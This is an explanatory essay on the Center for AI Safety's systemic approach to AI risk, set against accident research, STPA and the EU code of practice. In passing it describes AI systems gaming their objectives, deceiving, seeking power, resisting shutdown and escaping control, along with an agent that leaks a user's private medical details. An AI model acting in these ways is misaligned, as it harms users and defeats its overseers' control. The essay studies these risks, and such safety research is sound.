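# The Center for AI Safety's complex-systems and systemic-safety approach to AI risk

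## Accident research and the 2021 roadmap for machine learning safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit organization in San Francisco that works on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Since 2021, its director, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, and various co-authors have argued that people should study AI disasters much as accident researchers study nuclear plants and airliners. On this view, the danger comes partly from faulty components or badly behaved AI models, and partly from the organizations that build and run the technology, the competition between them, and the way small problems make one another worse. The obvious alternative is hazard-by-hazard analysis, which means listing the separate sources of danger, estimating each, and giving each its own safeguard.

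The argument appears in four works: a research roadmap from 2021, a guide to risk analysis from 2022, a survey of catastrophic risks from 2023 and a textbook from 2024. The ideas behind them are much older than worries about AI.

### Two ways to explain an accident

After an accident, investigators often trace the causes backwards until they reach one they consider the root cause, and then fix it. For example, they may find that a pump failed because a seal leaked, and that the seal leaked because nobody had replaced it. Another approach is to examine how several factors, most of them unremarkable alone, combined to cause the accident.

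The standard case is Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but two valves that maintenance workers had left closed blocked their flow, and a maintenance tag on the control panel hid one of the indicator lights that would have shown this. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because its panel light went out, but that meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Coolant drained away for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply because a misleading gauge made the system appear to hold too much water, and about half the core melted.

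The root cause could be the stuck valve, which suggests installing a better valve, or the operators' decision to cut the water, which suggests training operators better. The famous tag is a poor candidate. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident judged that the delay had little effect on the outcome beyond adding to the confusion. But that confusion was a large part of the accident, and it had no single source.

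The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Some are tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance spreads fast and leaves little time to think. Perrow argued that in a system that is both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a big one, however careful everybody is. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in these systems, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help much, since each adds another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power.

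Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organizations that would be expected to have such accidents but mostly had not, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. They called these high reliability organizations and attributed their safety to constant training, redundancy and a habit of reporting small errors. The pessimists replied that a good record may be partly luck. Scott Sagan's 1993 study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons mostly supported them, though a theory that predicts disaster "sooner or later" is hard to refute with any safety record.

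Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, approaches safety as a design problem, and Dobbe (2022) draws out the implications of her work for AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. In this view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system, including the people, organization, rules and machinery, and not to any single part. Reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Designers should therefore start by identifying the states the system must never enter, then find technical or organizational constraints that keep it out of them. Leveson also explains that control fails when the controller, whether human or computer, acts on a model of the process that no longer matches the process itself. This explanation fits Three Mile Island well, since the operators believed the plant had too much water when it was actually running dry.

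Dobbe's example from AI is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting did not brake for a truck that was crossing the highway. Tesla first said that neither the software nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board agreed that both drivers had made errors, but it also found that the design let a driver stop paying attention to the road for long stretches and use the feature in ways Tesla warned against. A better vision system would address the problem as Tesla described it, but addressing the problem the Board found would require limits on where and how people can use the feature.

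Dobbe complains that much AI safety research is confined to the model's objective, data and parameters, and therefore cannot explain accidents like this one. The complaint partly applied to Hendrycks in 2021.

### The 2021 roadmap

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda for people who work on machine learning (ML). At the time, Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini was at Google and John Schulman was at OpenAI. CAIS's approach starts with this roadmap, but the center was not founded until 2022, the same year as the guide to risk analysis. Of the four works, therefore, only the survey and the textbook are clearly the center's own.

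It sorts the field's problems into four areas:

- **Robustness** means building models that hold up under rare events and deliberate attack. The authors point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.
- **Monitoring** covers the tools with which people watch a model: detectors for unusual inputs, honest statements of confidence, and scans for hidden functions that an attacker planted or that nobody knew were there.
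- **Alignment** concerns goals. Designers have to give a system some measurable stand-in for what they want, and optimization finds the holes in it. In one boat-racing game a program piled up points by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.
- **Systemic safety** uses machine learning to make the setting around AI safer.

A footnote explains the division by way of a wet floor. Risk, in the authors' rough formula, is the prevalence of a hazard, times people's exposure to it, times the harm it does them. A warning sign cuts exposure, which is monitoring. Young adults take less harm from a fall than old people do, which is robustness. A fan that dries the floor is systemic safety. (Alignment has no counterpart in the puddle; it makes the AI system itself less of a hazard.)

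The roadmap draws on accident research mainly in its discussion of monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that high reliability organizations may one day run powerful AI systems, and they want anomaly detectors suited to those organizations. Such detectors should miss few anomalies, help explain where an anomaly came from, and raise few false alarms, because operators who get too many start ignoring them. This in effect sides with researchers who are optimistic that organizations can run hazardous technology safely. The roadmap mentions Three Mile Island once, alongside Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, as evidence that safety engineering is hard.

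The roadmap argues for starting safety work early, partly because early design choices are hard to change later. It cites a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense, which placed about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. It also cites the internet, which its designers built as an academic tool without security in mind and which engineers have been patching ever since. Finding the flaws in safety ideas also takes time, just as Alfred Kempe's proof of the four color theorem stood for years before anyone found its flaw.

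The 75% figure is about aircraft, and it isn't obvious that it applies to machine learning, where developers train a new generation of models every few months. It might, because a field's habits and the software built around its models last longer than any one model.

Another reason was that machine learning differs from the software that engineers already know how to make safe. Training produces a large set of weights that nobody can read, rather than rules written by programmers. The parts of a model do not separate neatly, its faults are hard to locate, and a short patch will not remove them.

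The remaining reason was competition. Companies gain by being first and cheap, regulators usually write strict rules only after a catastrophe, and governments may hesitate to restrict their own companies when foreign rivals are close behind. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed under pressure from its rival Airbus. Boeing put larger engines on an old airframe and added software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software acted on false readings, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues trace the crashes back beyond the sensor to unsafe design choices that Boeing made to keep pace and to its pressure on inspectors.

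This explanation is organizational, but it is still a causal chain in which competition led to shortcuts and shortcuts led to crashes. The roadmap does not discuss how the pressures interacted, which Perrow or Leveson would have wanted to know.

### What "systemic safety" meant in 2021

A model that does exactly what its makers intended can still be dangerous if the setting around it is insecure or turbulent. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, and an attacker who finds a hole in that software may be able to take control of a reliable model. Some models are also too dangerous to spread, so the computers that hold them must be secured against theft. Hacking took specialized skill in 2021, but Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the barrier to entry could drop sharply if people could train a machine learning model to do it, with power grids among the possible targets.

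"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses nuclear weapons as its example of turbulence. The weapons were a dependable technology throughout the Cold War, but misunderstanding and political turmoil among the people who controlled them brought the world to the brink of catastrophe several times. A reliable AI system controlled by a panicking institution would be dangerous in a similar way.

The roadmap proposes a research program for each condition. Researchers should address insecurity by applying machine learning to cyberdefense: detecting intruders and impersonators, recognizing disguised malware, noticing when a program sends data it should not, predicting the next phase of an attack, and searching code for vulnerabilities and eventually repairing them. They should address turbulence by building tools for political leaders and military command centers. Some of these tools would forecast events,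 and researchers could test them on pivotal moments in history while withholding all later data. Others would raise considerations that their users had missed, supplying earlier cases, base rates, the names of those affected and alternative courses of action. The roadmap describes this second program as speculative and warns that a forecasting tool could lead its users to rely on it too much or take more risks.

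The roadmap also scored its twelve problems from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Only cyberdefense scored three for both neglect and tractability, because few papers at the leading conferences addressed it and many easy gains were available. Forecasting and decision tools scored two on all three measures.

This part of the roadmap is much narrower than a general theory of systemic risk. It is a short list of things that machine learning researchers could build to improve the environment around AI systems, and it focuses on technical projects because the expected readers were technical. The roadmap acknowledges that the list is incomplete, that policy work will be essential, and that technical fixes for social problems have limits. It cites wider systemic factors, such as an organization's safety culture or a race between developers, as reasons to do safety research,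 but does not explain how they interact. It also has nothing like Leveson's analysis, which treats the institution as part of the system that may fail. Even its closing appeal for all four areas together rests on defense in depth, the layering of imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

### Forecasting and cyberdefense since then

Forecasting has proved fairly easy to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a test called ForecastBench, which asks AI models and people about events that have not happened yet. This is cleaner than the historical test the roadmap proposed, because the answers do not exist when the forecasts are made. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given for an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering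 "50%" to every question scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Extending the trend, it expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Those scores predate every model released in 2026, so the gap is probably smaller now and may have closed.

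That would meet the roadmap's technical aim. It might not make a crisis safer, because a tournament score is weak evidence of how a frightened leader would use a good forecast.

Cyberdefense has moved further, with more mixed results. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. But *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of them had already come up in an outside audit in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, because every option risked breaking other people's software or creating a new weakness, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.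 Work stalled and restarted for months. Researchers using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI then examined the code, and the fix became the top priority after a report on 11 August 2026 made the full danger clear.

So AI helped PHP in much the way hoped for in the roadmap. But for one of the two flaws, the obstacle had been that a small, overworked group could not decide what to do, not that the flaw was hard to find. The AI-assisted reports gave the group a reason to decide. Greig cites an estimate from the security firm Cisco Talos that even with the patch released, about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive it, many because they run versions that the project no longer updates.

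PHP was not an isolated case. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point experts had seen no matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had now observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more exhaustively, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks.

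Dave Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, had explained in September why attackers would gain more than defenders, at least for a while. Automated tools need a clear test of success, and an attack provides one because the break-in either works or fails. Defense has no such test, and it happens on live systems, where a bad patch can do as much damage as an intruder, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon does not consider autonomous defense ready to rely on. The NCSC is nonetheless planning a national system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The two years of argument over PHP illustrate Chismon's point fairly well.

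Hendrycks and colleagues recognized that defensive tools can also help attackers. They thought that work on attack and work on defense might stop serving each other in future, and they advised researchers to concentrate on techniques that are "clearly defensive". Some of their own proposals fit that description. A program that detects intruders is of little use to an intruder, except perhaps to rehearse against. But they also proposed searching code for vulnerabilities, which works the same way for attackers and defenders. The software behind the attacks that the NCSC described began as a way for defenders to test their own systems. Similarly, both attackers and serious defenders adopted hacking tools such as Metasploit in the 2000s, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank. Its fairly calm conclusion is that the worst disruption tends to come before defenders have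 adapted.

If that is right, the label on the tool matters less than who searches for flaws first and how quickly everyone else installs the patch. A patch can also help attackers by revealing the flaws it fixes. The PHP developers had given their patch to software distributors in advance so that users could update as soon as the flaws became public. Greig reports that, according to the developers, one distributor, Chainguard, published the patch early, so any attacker could study it before the official release.

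## The 2022 guide to analyzing catastrophic risk

The 2021 roadmap used past accidents mainly as reasons to take safety seriously. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois tried to give AI researchers some of the tools that accident researchers use. The paper is a guide for people who want to know whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely. "X-risk" means existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, most obviously by causing extinction.

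### The risk equation

The guide begins with definitions. A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to cause harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Together they give:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the hazard is. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building its plant far from towns, and reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. This is the roadmap's wet-floor formula again, with the warning that "×" only means that the terms interact, not that anyone should put in numbers and multiply them. For example, protective clothing matters much more around dangerous chemicals than around harmless ones.

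Hendrycks and Mazeika then assign the roadmap's four research areas to the terms of the equation:

| Research area | What it should reduce |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Exposure |
| Alignment | Hazards that come from the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power |
| Systemic safety | All three terms |

The 2022 guide gives systemic safety a broader role than it had in 2021. The earlier wet-floor example compared it to a fan drying the floor, which reduces only the hazard.

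A longer version of the equation divides the result by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of such an event is infinite. This treats the equation as literal arithmetic, which they had just warned against. It also gives little help in choosing what to work on, since halving an infinite risk leaves it infinite. The extra term is more useful as a reminder that recovery matters and is impossible after some accidents.

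### Nines of reliability

The guide does use real arithmetic to measure reliability. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of "nines" is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks, unlike the risks of most technologies, never become small enough to accept, because humanity cannot survive even one failure and learn from it. If such catastrophes strike at random at a constant average rate, each added nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes civilization last ten times as long on average. On this simple model, the tenth nine is as worth pursuing as the second.

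Defense in depth is one way to gain nines. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards, each of which stops 90% of dangerous failures. The chance that a failure gets past all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which amounts to four nines.

If a shared flaw defeats all four safeguards in 1% of cases, perhaps because they all rely on the same language model to recognize danger, the chance of a failure getting through becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 100, and the company is down to two nines. A fifth safeguard with the same flaw would barely help. Testing the safeguards separately might not reveal the flaw, because each one would still stop about 89% of failures. The company has to look for what the safeguards have in common.

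The guide's other design principles include separation of duties, so that nobody can control or misuse the system alone, and loose coupling, which addresses Perrow's point that tight coupling contributes to accidents.

Nines also have a more basic limit, since they measure only how often a system does what somebody specified. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. Even if its developers remove every measurable bias from its output, officers using it may still make more arrests in neighborhoods that police already patrol too heavily. Developers may then retrain the model on those arrest records. The software could be extremely reliable while this loop made policing less fair.

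### Contributing factors

People who fund or review safety research often ask how a project would prevent a particular disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to demand a direct answer for every project. The demand relies on the root-cause view of accidents, which leaves out important causes that are remote or diffuse. They would rather ask which contributing factors a project would change.

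The guide's list of factors starts with safety culture, which Leveson considers the most important one to fix. Another is the cost of safety features, since designers are more likely to include cheap ones. Incentives matter because researchers may get little reward for work that makes a model safer without making it more capable. Pressure to be productive or to beat competitors can lead teams to cut corners and ignore warning signs. The list also includes the staff and computing power available to safety teams, the judgment of leaders, the quality of monitoring and inspection, social pressure, and regulation.

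The guide's running example is anomaly detection, which is software that detects when a model receives unusual inputs or behaves strangely. A detector can help directly by triggering a shutdown before things get worse. Better detectors also help indirectly, by reducing the false-alarm problem that the roadmap described and by making inspection easier. A reviewer who asked only which disaster the detector would prevent would miss these indirect benefits.

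In a series of online essays from the same year, Hendrycks and a co-author defended indirect benefits by comparing them to public health. Smoking does not always cause cancer, and a doctor may be unable to tell whether it caused a particular patient's tumor, but avoiding cigarettes is still a good way to avoid cancer. They acknowledged that the comparison's main weakness is that researchers learned about smoking by comparing large numbers of people, whereas nobody could observe anything after an existential catastrophe. They therefore relied on factors that have mattered in other hazardous industries.

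That is reasonable, but it relies on analogy and doesn't weight the items on the list. With a list this long, researchers can claim that almost any project improves something on it. The essays describe a similar problem, in which research with only an indirect connection to catastrophe can drift from its purpose, especially when the researchers never cared much about that purpose. The guide's main check is to ask researchers to measure whether their work improves safety without making models more capable in general.

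### Spreading research over many approaches

The essays also argue that the field should spread its effort across approaches, much as an investor diversifies a portfolio. An individual may do best by specializing, but if everybody chooses the approach that looks best and it fails, the whole field fails. The essays give the example of the early AI safety community, which put much of its effort into reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to the essays, this left too few people working on other kinds of deep learning, which came to look at least as promising.

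A reader objected to the comparison. Investors diversify because they dislike variance, and they will accept a lower expected return to reduce it. The reader argued that people trying to prevent an existential catastrophe should not care about variance and should back whichever approach offers the largest expected reduction in risk. Alignment research might also reduce the risk only once it is fully mature, the reader added, in which case it could make sense to put everything into the approach most likely to succeed. The reader still leaned toward a diverse portfolio, because trying several approaches reveals which ones work.

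The objection is right about variance, and I think that defeats the investment analogy. But the essays contain a better argument: the factors behind safety multiply. A technical solution is worth little if the company that builds the most powerful system will not pay to use it. Suppose safety is the product of two factors, each proportional to the effort spent on it. An even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a 90–10 split gives only 0.09. Spreading effort here raises the expected result, regardless of how much one cares about variance. The disagreement then depends on whether the factors really multiply and whether half-finished work is worth anything.

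### Thresholds for one hazard at a time

The guide stays closer to hazard-by-hazard analysis than its argument about causes suggests. It lists eight speculative hazards, including weaponization, deception and people's growing dependence on machines, and its equation applies to one hazard at a time. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose calculating the total risk by weighting the risk from each hazard by the hazard's probability. But they also write that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent", which makes that total unreliable.

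Assessing risks separately could greatly underestimate their expected harm. As a made-up example, suppose that a large cyberattack and a collapse of public trust each have a 10% chance of happening in the next decade. Either one alone does 1 unit of harm, but together they do 100, because nobody believes the government's instructions for recovering from the attack. Assessing them separately gives an expected harm of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. But if they are independent, each has a 9% chance of happening alone and there is a 1% chance that both happen, so the expected harm is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.18, nearly six times as high. The gap is even larger if a common cause makes them coincide more often.

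Companies and regulators have nonetheless built their rules mainly around separate hazards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in late 2025 with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such frameworks typically name some dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and describe the protections the company will add when a model reaches it.

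The code is voluntary, but it is the standard way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter covers only the few companies that make the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting explain, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the core of the Act's definition of "systemic risk" is risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A reader of Perrow might instead expect the term to mean risk that arises from interactions.

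The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies to assess a fixed set of risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and to look for others. For each fixed risk, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. They add a safety margin, and they may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers companies a sample template in which the unacceptable tier for cyber offense is a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously.

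This has advantages. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, so they cannot quietly relax it when a release is due. Companies must also publish summaries of their frameworks and risk assessments, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes, so outsiders can check some of the reasoning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that numerical tiers clarify how a dangerous capability relates to the harm people should expect from it. Specifying in advance what level of safety culture should stop a release would be much harder.

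The code requires companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level and to promote a healthy risk culture. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also uses the first requirement as a benchmark. Companies must even show that the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. But the measurable tiers apply to each risk separately, and each company has to work out how to combine them. The cyberattack and the collapse of trust could each stay below their thresholds without the company examining them together.

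### Leveson's method applied to AI

Systems researchers do have a method for finding dangerous combinations, including those in which no part breaks. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that people want to avoid. Analysts then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators as well as software, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each of those situations could arise.

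*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2022) is based on interviews from the summer of 2022 with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers showed participants System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and an older method in which engineers list the ways each component could fail, then multiply scores for severity, likelihood and detection. Participants liked the structure of both methods, and many liked that STPA starts with the people who could be harmed.

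Participants doubted that their companies would use STPA, because it takes time and cooperation between teams, and companies rewarded product teams for launching products. One manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants also wondered how anyone could draw the diagram for a large language model, which has no single use. These were first impressions from people who had not tried the method on a real project. Still, most of the obstacles they described are on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of contributing factors, which suggests that companies with a poor safety culture may also be the least likely to adopt a method that would reveal the problem.

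Companies do not seem to have been quick to adopt STPA since. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading companies' frameworks set capability thresholds but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius proposed STPA as a complement to the thresholds. Researchers have gone further than the companies. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method to AI and reports that it can find sources of harm in both the development and the operation of a system.

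Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of an AI agent that manages a calendar and can read events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment at a clinic for a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, which reveals private information even though every tool worked properly.

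Doshi and colleagues use a version of STPA to list what the user and the other attendees value, define losses in terms of those values, and derive two requirements. The agent must promptly tell attendees about changes, and it must not reveal private details without permission. They then turn the requirements into exact rules, which software outside the agent would enforce by checking each action before it happens. The rules forbid some actions, require others, allow some without approval, and allow others only with the user's consent.

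The team tested the rules on a mathematical model of the system, using a program that examines every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program soon found sequences that leaked private information without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than catching most leaks, but it depends on someone labeling the private information correctly, and the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules. They also chose a narrow task because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything, a similar problem to the one the practitioners had raised in 2022.

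*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also applies STPA to software that uses language models to help with hazard analysis. The analysis found dangers such as a model's instructions changing between runs and the software emailing a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem. None of these studies measured whether STPA reduces accidents, so the evidence so far shows only that it finds problems people might otherwise miss.

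### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a separate argument for looking at whole systems. Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system escapes control and causes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative kind, in which smaller harms build up and worsen one another, leaving society less able to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

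The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, automated many jobs, spread surveillance and left household devices open to hackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people do not trust official information, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI system sets out to destroy humanity, and an analyst in 2039 might reasonably have called any one of these problems serious but survivable.

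The guide sharply distinguishes ordinary risks, where some level of reliability is good enough, from existential ones, where no level is. This distinction is awkward if ordinary harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, because then nobody can set an acceptable level for each of them separately.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse might spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, and most societies recovered from COVID-19. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges the complexity and calls for monitoring across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread between banks, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.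 The paper does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so the accumulative view does not yet give regulators anything as definite as the tiers in the EU code.

Keeping hazards separate also has an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists accumulative catastrophe as one of five risks from advanced AI, alongside takeover by a misaligned system, deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the five rest on quite different assumptions, so someone who finds one far-fetched still has reason to worry about the others. A single account in which all the hazards interact lacks that advantage. But they argue that a race between countries to build the most powerful AI would make many such risks worse at once, much as a shared flaw can defeat several safeguards together.

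## The 2023 account of races and organizational accidents

The 2022 guide recommended that researchers look beyond single hazards but included little about how one danger leads to another. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) tried to explain this to a general audience. They group the risks by cause. Malicious use involves people who intend harm, such as terrorists who use AI to design a virus. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the way developers work. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot stop from pursuing goals nobody wanted them to have.

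A short discussion near the end of the paper connects the four risks. In one example, a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security, a model leaks, and somebody uses it to do harm. In another, a company that is rushing and has a weak safety culture mistakes capabilities research for safety research. Its models improve faster, competition intensifies, and developers have less time to learn how to control their models.

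These illustrations don't include estimates of how strong each link is, so a reader can't use them to decide which link to break first. They do give someone who worries only about terrorists a reason to care how hard AI companies compete.

### Why a reasonable choice can endanger everyone

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a military leader deciding whether to give weapons more autonomy. Doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons, which could mean human extinction, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders often see a war as a fight for their country's existence, so this leader may accept the 10% risk.

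If building the weapons removes the risk of defeat, building them is the better choice as long as the leader thinks defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction, since 0.10 ÷ 0.99 is about 0.101. But the enemy's leader can reason the same way. If both build, and the two risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and neither side gains an advantage. Both would be better off if neither built the weapons, but a side that stopped alone would risk defeat.

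The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the 99% figure, which is so high only because the leader expects the enemy to go ahead. An agreement that each side could verify would lower it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend international coordination, regulation that holds every developer to the same standard, and perhaps public control of the most general systems. They consider failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

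"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes the same pattern in business, where a developer that slows down for safety may lose its market to one that does not. Besides Boeing, its examples include the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and manufacture in 25 months while imports were taking its customers. The car's fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. But these examples leave out competitive companies that had no disasters. Airlines compete fiercely and have become extremely safe, largely under strict regulation. Their record supports the paper's proposed remedy of regulation more than the idea that competition always overrides safety.

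### The Flash Crash as a model for war

Faster weapons pressure armed forces to automate their responses, because people cannot keep up. If two countries do this, one false alarm could set off automatic attacks and counterattacks before anybody understood what was happening. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war". They contrast it with a false alarm in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it.

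The name comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the survey attributes to trading algorithms that amplified ordinary market fluctuations. US regulators gave a somewhat different account in their official report that September. Investors were already nervous about European debt when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

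An exceptionally large and badly designed order started the feedback loop. The survey cites a 2017 study by Andrei Kirilenko and other economists, which found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Because their programs were trading as usual, in a market that could not absorb the trades, this resembles Perrow's kind of accident more than a malfunction.

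The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The crash supports the claim that automated systems can do great damage before people react, but it also suggests that a safeguard can work if it is installed in advance. Two hostile armies have no exchange that can impose a pause on both of them. One safeguard that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is a commitment by nuclear-armed countries that only a human may decide to launch nuclear weapons.

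### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

The survey also treats competition as a form of natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI meets all three conditions. Developers make many different systems, they build new models from successful ones and copy their rivals, and some systems win more users than others.

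A trait that helps a system spread should become common, whether or not anybody wanted it. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the law-abiding system may lose business. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish and that people will eventually lose control of them. Hendrycks argues this at greater length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

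"Selfish" here covers any trait that expands the influence of AIs at people's expense. A program that puts people out of work is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a person, and so is an ordinary machine such as a power loom. Markets plausibly select for this kind of selfishness, but the alarming conclusion requires selection for deceit and resistance to being switched off, which is harder to establish.

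Boudry and Friederich challenge this step in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has made many dogs meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Predicting which traits will spread therefore requires knowing who controls reproduction. Companies still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich compare AI to a domesticated species. They add that engineers make large, planned changes and that good ideas spread between unrelated products, whereas natural selection works best on small changes that parents pass to their offspring.

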